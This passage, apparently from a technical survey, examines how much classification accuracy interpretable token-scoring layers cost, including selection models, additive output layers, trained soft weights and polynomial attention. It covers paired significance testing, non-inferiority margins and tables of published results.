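Existing software implements many of these baselines. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source Python library for Hugging Face models with ten methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and leave-one-out (listed as "occlusion"). It also includes two faithfulness tests, which delete or insert tokens in ranked order. *EvalxNLP* (2025) offers eight methods and scores them on faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. Edin and colleagues have released a package for normalised scores, and Zhou and Shah have released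 one for beam search. Random, position and rarity rankings take only a few lines of code.

Toolkit support varies by model. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues had to write their own versions of the gradient and deletion methods for DeBERTa-v3 because the standard toolkits only partly support its unusual form of attention.

The default settings also need checking. Interpreto explains logits, multiplies gradients by the input and reports one score per word. If the new layer scores word pieces, the tester has to combine these into word scores before comparing the two methods. Otherwise the test may delete "enjoyable" for one method and only "able" for the other, and the difference in their test scores won't show which explanation is more faithful.

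## How much accuracy the layers cost

A layer whose scores beat all these baselines may still be a poor choice if adding it makes the classifier less accurate. This section gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, so a negative number means that the classifier improved.

### How to measure the cost

A fair comparison uses the same encoder, training data and amount of training for the classifiers with and without the layer. The amount of training is the easiest to get wrong, because many of these methods train for longer. Masked fine-tuning takes roughly twice as many epochs as ordinary fine-tuning. RTP, Brinner and Zarrieß's single network for classifying and producing masks, also needs extra epochs, because the masks converge more slowly than the class predictions. If the ordinary classifier gets only half the training, an accuracy gain from the extra training may be wrongly attributed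 to the layer.

Accuracies from other papers can't replace this baseline, and sometimes even two tables in one paper don't match. For PLMR, the selection method that splits BERT in two, Yuan and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy in one comparison and 85.6% in another, both for beer appearance with about 10% of the tokens kept. The two comparisons use results from different earlier papers, and probably their settings too. A builder who took the baseline from one table and the layer's accuracy from the other could find a large loss or gain that isn't real.

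One training run of each classifier is not enough to measure the lost accuracy. Over three seeds on Portuguese texts, Laya's accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 74.9% with Brom and Weigang's additive output layer, and from 96.0% to 97.2% with the ordinary output layer.

Both classifiers should label the same test texts, so that the tester can count their disagreements. Let b be the number of texts that only the ordinary classifier gets right, c the number that only the classifier with the layer gets right, and n the number of test texts. Then

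cost = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the two classifiers get 93% and 91% of 2,000 texts right, with 90 texts that only the first gets right (b) and 50 that only the second gets right (c). Accuracy drops by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.2. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to between 0.3 and 3.7. The paired interval describes only these two trained models. To support a claim about the design, the tester has to train several of each and resample both the runs and the texts.

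A real loss can go undetected in a small test set, so an interval that includes zero doesn't show that a layer leaves accuracy unchanged. Brom and Weigang set a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate, before looking at the data. They call a classifier non-inferior only if the interval excludes any loss larger than that margin. With a margin of 2 points, Laya fine-tuned on 4,000 labelled examples was non-inferior to Jev, because the interval for the difference ran from −1.5 to +1.5. With 3,500 examples the lower end was −2.1, so non-inferiority was not established. The layer in the invented example would fail the same test, because it could lower accuracy by as much as 3.2 points.

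For a selection model, the tester also has to report the share of tokens kept, because a selector that keeps the whole text loses no accuracy but provides no explanation.

### Why points mislead near the ceiling

On IMDb film reviews, Xie and colleagues report 95.4% accuracy for an ordinary ELECTRA classifier and 93.1% for one whose token scores they trained for comprehensiveness. That is a cost of 2.3 points, which sounds small. But the error rate rises from 4.6% to 6.9%, so the classifier makes half as many errors again. In general,

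relative increase in errors = cost / (100 − accuracy without the layer)

Brinner and Zarrieß report a loss of the same size as the one on IMDb, but on a harder task, where a selection model scored 75.3 F1 and an ordinary classifier 77.6. If those scores were accuracies, errors would rise by only about 10%. For someone who has to correct the mistakes by hand, the loss on IMDb adds proportionally much more work.

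### Costs in published evaluations

The table gives percentages. The film-review and abstract rows are F1 scores, and the others are accuracies.

| Design | Test set | Without | With | Cost in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft weights, sufficiency loss | IMDb / SNLI | 95.4 / 91.2 | 95.2 / 90.3 | 0.2 / 0.9 | Xie and colleagues, 2024 |
| Soft weights, comprehensiveness loss | IMDb / SNLI | 95.4 / 91.2 | 93.1 / 87.5 | 2.3 / 3.7 | Xie and colleagues, 2024 |
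| Soft weights, consistency loss | IMDb / SNLI | 95.4 / 91.2 | 87.6 / 84.7 | 7.8 / 6.5 | Xie and colleagues, 2024 |
| Soft masks (RTP) | Film reviews / abstracts | 96.5 / 77.6 | 97.5 / 77.7 | −1.0 / −0.1 | Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025 |
| Selector and predictor | Film reviews / abstracts | 96.5 / 77.6 | 93.0 / 75.3 | 3.5 / 2.3 | Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025 |
| Selector and predictor with A2R | Film reviews / abstracts | 96.5 / 77.6 | 95.5 / 65.4 | 1.0 / 12.2 | Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025 |
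| Additive output layer | Portuguese / English requests | 96.0–97.2 | 61.4–74.9 / 58.9–71.3 | 28.7 / 31.8 | Brom and Weigang, 2026 |
| Additive layer with penalised remainder | Portuguese / English requests | 96.0–97.2 | about 93 | 3.7 / 3.8 | Brom and Weigang, 2026 |
| Polynomial attention | e-SNLI | 76.62 | 77.45 | −0.83 | Tongloy and colleagues, 2026 |
| Masked fine-tuning (no layer) | 16 datasets | – | – | no loss found | Madsen and colleagues, 2024 |

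The first three rows use the same module, IvRA, with different training losses. SNLI contains the same sentence pairs as e-SNLI, without the human highlights. On both datasets, the sufficiency loss lowers accuracy the least and the consistency loss lowers it the most. Xie and colleagues report no spread for these accuracies, so the 0.2-point drop may well be noise, but the 7.8-point drop is too large to dismiss.

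Training with several losses can lower accuracy less than training with just one of them. The comprehensiveness loss alone lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on IMDb and 3.7 on SNLI, but adding the sufficiency loss reduced these drops to 1.1 and 2.8 points. Training with all four losses, including simulatability, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on IMDb and 2.7 on SNLI, about half as much as the consistency loss alone. Perhaps the other losses weaken the effect of the consistency loss. However, the explanations scored worse on each measure when training combined several losses.

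RTP should reduce accuracy very little, because its classifier trains on whole texts and reads the whole text. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its small lead to differences between training runs.

The same caution applies to the losses of the selection models. All the film-review scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of about 200 reviews, so a loss of 3.5 points is about seven reviews. If two equally good classifiers disagreed on 13 reviews, one of them would get at least seven more right than the other about 9% of the time. The result is more convincing because all four selection models with a reported classification score did worse than the ordinary classifier on both datasets.

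The abstracts come from papers in invasion biology, and the classifier has to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. The remedies for selection made accuracy worse on this task. A2R lost 12.2 points. Another version adds a network that classifies from the rejected tokens, so that the selector learns to leave no evidence in them. It lost only 1.0 point on film reviews but 7.3 on the abstracts. Some papers address several hypotheses, so one rationale has to cover all of them. The dataset also has only 954 papers, which is few for training several networks against each other.

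The plain selector and predictor in these rows is Lei and colleagues' 2016 design. HardKuma (2019) and FRESH (2020) changed how the selector trains, but their predictors still receive only part of the text. UNIREX, published by Aaron Chan and colleagues in 2022, trains for accuracy and faithfulness together and uses a separate network to extract the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß still list reduced classification performance as a common problem of selection models.

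The additive output layer loses by far the most accuracy. Brom and Weigang trained it with the same recipe and seeds as the ordinary output layer and tested both on classifying voice-assistant requests into five intents. The additive layer's accuracy was lower by 26.6 to 30.8 points in Portuguese and 29.7 to 34.1 points in English (95% intervals). In one run, the classifier got only 69.2% of its training examples right, so it was too restricted to learn the task. A likely reason is that each position adds its contribution without regard to what the others add.

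The drop in accuracy alone understates the additive layer's disadvantage. Suppose a company lets the classifier act without review only when it is confident enough to be right 95% of the time. In Brom and Weigang's tests, the ordinary output layer could decide 998 or 999 of every 1,000 requests under this rule, while the additive layer could decide only 260 to 379. The additive layer still missed the 95% target in 8 to 11% of the trials, whereas the ordinary layer met it in all of them.

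The penalised remainder reduces the accuracy loss to less than 4 points, but this still roughly doubles the errors because the ordinary classifier makes so few. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rises from 0.01–0.02 to 0.06–0.09. A weaker penalty nearly eliminates the accuracy loss. In one run with λ = 0.1, accuracy was 96.7% in Portuguese and 96.1% in English, but the additive part accounted for only 62% of the variation between options.

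In the table, polynomial attention appears to lose no accuracy. With three runs of each model, the 95% interval for its lead over the softmax transformer is about −1 to +3 points, so Tongloy and colleagues rightly call the two level. But the bag of embeddings, which ignores word order, is level with both at 77.79%. These are small networks without pretrained word vectors. The ordinary ELECTRA of Xie and colleagues gets 91.2% on SNLI, so replacing a pretrained encoder with the polynomial transformer would lower accuracy by about 14 points.

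The loss in accuracy can be measured against two baselines. Comparison with the same network without the layer isolates the layer's effect, while comparison with the best classifier the builder could otherwise deploy shows how much accuracy users would lose.

Masked fine-tuning adds no layer, but anyone who uses it to make deletion tests valid needs to know how it affects accuracy. Madsen and colleagues trained two sizes of RoBERTa this way, with five seeds per dataset. Accuracy on unmasked text did not fall, and on some tasks it rose, probably because the masking acts as regularisation. When they masked every training example instead of leaving half of each batch unmasked, performance fell and training often failed to converge. Even with the unmasked half, the larger RoBERTa had unstable runs on two artificial question-answering tasks, with up to three of the five runs affected.

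The most encouraging results come from language models that generate text, not from classifiers. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained models with and without an additive layer of human-readable concepts, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the layer added a small offset that stayed constant with scale. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison mixes the effects of the layer and of less training, so the runs with and without the layer are better evidence. Neither result shows what happens when a builder adds a layer to an already trained encoder and fine-tunes it on a few thousand labelled texts, which gives the model much less chance to adapt.

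### What raises or lowers the cost

Two studies report the accuracy of selection models that keep about 10, 20 and 30% of the tokens. They compare these models only with each other, so they show how accuracy changes with the number of tokens kept, but not the total accuracy lost by selecting tokens. Each accuracy in the table is an average over the appearance, smell and palate of beers.

| Method | 10% kept | 20% kept | 30% kept |
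|---|---|---|---|
| Original design with a GRU (Liu and colleagues) | 82.4% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| PLMR with BERT (Yuan and colleagues) | 90.4% | 88.7% | 90.2% |

Rationale length makes little difference here. For smell, PLMR's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.5% as rationale length increased from 10% to 20%, then rose to 93.0% at 30%. A longer rationale can include the best shorter one plus words that the predictor ignores, so the drop must come from the selection that training happened to find, or from chance. If a builder's own curve goes up and down like this, it needs more seeds.

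Beer reviews are an easy case because a sentence or two is usually enough to determine each rating. Selection lowers accuracy much more when the evidence consists of many weak hints. Suppose a text contains 15 independent hints, each pointing to the right class with probability 0.7. A classifier that follows the majority of all 15 is right 95% of the time, compared with 78% for one that follows the majority of three random hints. Keeping only a fifth of the evidence therefore lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points.

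A selector can avoid that loss of accuracy by reading all 15 hints, working out the majority and keeping three hints that agree with it. The predictor is then right 95% of the time again, but the rationale omits every hint that pointed the other way. If short rationales don't reduce accuracy on a task where evidence is spread out, the builder should check whether the selector is doing the classifying.

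The encoder matters too. With about 19.5% of the tokens kept, PLMR had these results for the appearance of beers:

| Encoder | Accuracy, base size | Accuracy, large size | Agreement with human highlights (F1), base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.3% | 92.1% | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| ELECTRA | 87.6% | 90.9% | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | 84.2% | 91.7% | 87.5 | 89.0 |

The larger encoders classified 3 to 8 points better from rationales of nearly the same quality. They would probably also do better on the full text, so this result doesn't show that they lost less accuracy. A weak encoder can hide a loss. If the ordinary classifier barely uses word order, a layer that restricts how words interact lowers its accuracy little. The e-SNLI results fit this explanation, since the bag of embeddings did as well as either transformer.

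For trained soft weights, the choice of loss affects accuracy most. Xie and colleagues suggest that the sufficiency loss reduces accuracy only slightly because finding a few decisive words also helps classification. The comprehensiveness loss rewards a drop in confidence when the highly weighted words are removed, so it may discourage the classifier from using other evidence that would have helped it classify a difficult text correctly. The consistency loss is not directly related to choosing the right class.

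### Accuracy on other kinds of text

Researchers usually measure how much accuracy these layers lose on test texts that resemble the training texts, where a classifier can score well by using shortcuts. Brom and Weigang give an example, though it involves no token-scoring layer. They fine-tuned Laya to recognise fake news in Portuguese, and it reached 98.3% accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 34.3 points when they removed the punctuation from the test texts, because true and false articles in this dataset are punctuated differently.

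| Training text | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy without punctuation and capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 60.6% |
| Without punctuation and capitals | 90.9% | 93.1% |

The second classifier scores 7.4 points lower on the original test set but 32.5 points higher on text without the shortcut. A layer that stopped a classifier from using punctuation would show a similar drop in an ordinary evaluation, yet it might still be the better choice for articles from a new source.

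It is less clear whether token-scoring layers have this benefit. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which selection acts as a kind of data cleaning, and a predictor trained on the rationales may be more robust or generalise better. This is plausible because, if the selector drops a misleading sentence appended to a review, the predictor never receives it. But the selector still processes the sentence and may select it. Ordinary selection can also create its own shortcuts, like the full stops in Liu and colleagues' beer reviews.

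The paper's direct evidence on unfamiliar data is weak. With A2I, its remedy for such shortcuts, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 63.7% on a graph dataset from a benchmark for out-of-distribution data, with standard deviations of about 3 points over five seeds. The comparison is also between two selection models, so it doesn't show an advantage over an ordinary classifier.

A builder who mainly wants robustness may not need one of these layers. In exploratory runs, Brom and Weigang added typos to the training texts, which made the classifier more accurate on noisy text without lowering its accuracy on clean text.

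### Is there a trade-off at all?

In principle, a layer can't raise the best possible accuracy, because an ordinary classifier with enough capacity could learn any function that a classifier with the layer can. With unlimited data and perfect training, a classifier with the layer could at best match the ordinary one. It would be less accurate wherever the best classifier breaks the layer's rule. For instance, a layer that strictly sums over words can't let "not" change the meaning of "bad". The additive layer's large loss of accuracy and the selection models' consistent losses fit this argument.

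But real classifiers are trained imperfectly on limited data, so a restriction can help them avoid bad solutions. The unconstrained polynomial transformer of Tongloy and colleagues reached 78.98%, 2.4 points above the softmax transformer of the same size. That lead is clear over three runs, though better tuning of the softmax model might reduce it.

Some of the measured accuracy loss also comes from poor training, not from the guarantee that the predictor receives only the selected tokens. Adding A2I to the training of the original selection design kept this guarantee and raised accuracy in eight of nine beer-review settings. Accuracy in the ninth was unchanged, and the average gain was 2.3 points.

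Making an explanation faithful doesn't always require changing the predictions. The two additive classifiers in the earlier "not bad" example were equally accurate, but the contributions matched the words' Shapley values in only one of them.

To test whether greater faithfulness lowers accuracy, an evaluation has to measure both on the same trained model. Xie and colleagues come close, but they report separate faithfulness scores for softmax and sparsemax without separating the accuracies, so a reader can't tell whether the model with 95.2% accuracy on IMDb is the one with the very good sufficiency score of 0.040. The selection studies by Liu and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues report accuracy and agreement with human highlights, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues measure accuracy and faithfulness on the same models after masked fine-tuning,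 but they have no valid faithfulness score for the ordinary models to compare with.

Brinner and Zarrieß do report both for each model. These are their results on the biology abstracts:

| Model | F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with sampled Shapley values | 77.6 | 0.587 | −0.012 |
| RTP | 77.7 | 0.697 | 0.088 |
| Selector and predictor | 75.3 | 0.367 | −0.052 |
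| Selector, predictor and a network for rejected tokens | 70.3 | 0.472 | 0.017 |
| Selector and predictor with A2R | 65.4 | 0.338 | 0.128 |

These results show no sign of a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensiveness, since the two most accurate models also have the highest comprehensiveness. But part of that pattern comes from the measure itself. Brinner and Zarrieß use the drop in the probability of the correct class, which can't exceed the starting probability. Less accurate models usually start lower, so they tend to get lower comprehensiveness regardless of how good their explanations are. The plain selection model has the best sufficiency in the table, which is what it was designed for. Deletion scores also don't reflect the guarantee that its predictor never reads the rejected tokens.

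Tongloy and colleagues' models are easier to compare, because their flip rates don't depend on how high the probabilities are. When they added GELU to the unconstrained polynomial transformer, it lost 1.9 points of accuracy and much of its flip rate. Another of their models, a small attention layer meant for quantum hardware, had high deletion scores with only 67% accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a weak indicator of how good the explanations are, since they can improve while accuracy rises slightly and remain good when accuracy is poor.

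Interpretable layers seem to reduce accuracy when they remove evidence or interactions that the task needs, as short rationales do when the evidence is spread across the text. The drop in accuracy seems small or absent when the classifier still uses the whole text and only its training changes, unless the training adds an objective unrelated to the task, such as the consistency loss.

A layer that lowers accuracy also doesn't necessarily give better explanations. In Brom and Weigang's tests, SLALOM, which doesn't lower accuracy, matched the ordinary classifier's Shapley values far better than either version of the additive layer matched the Shapley values of its own classifier.
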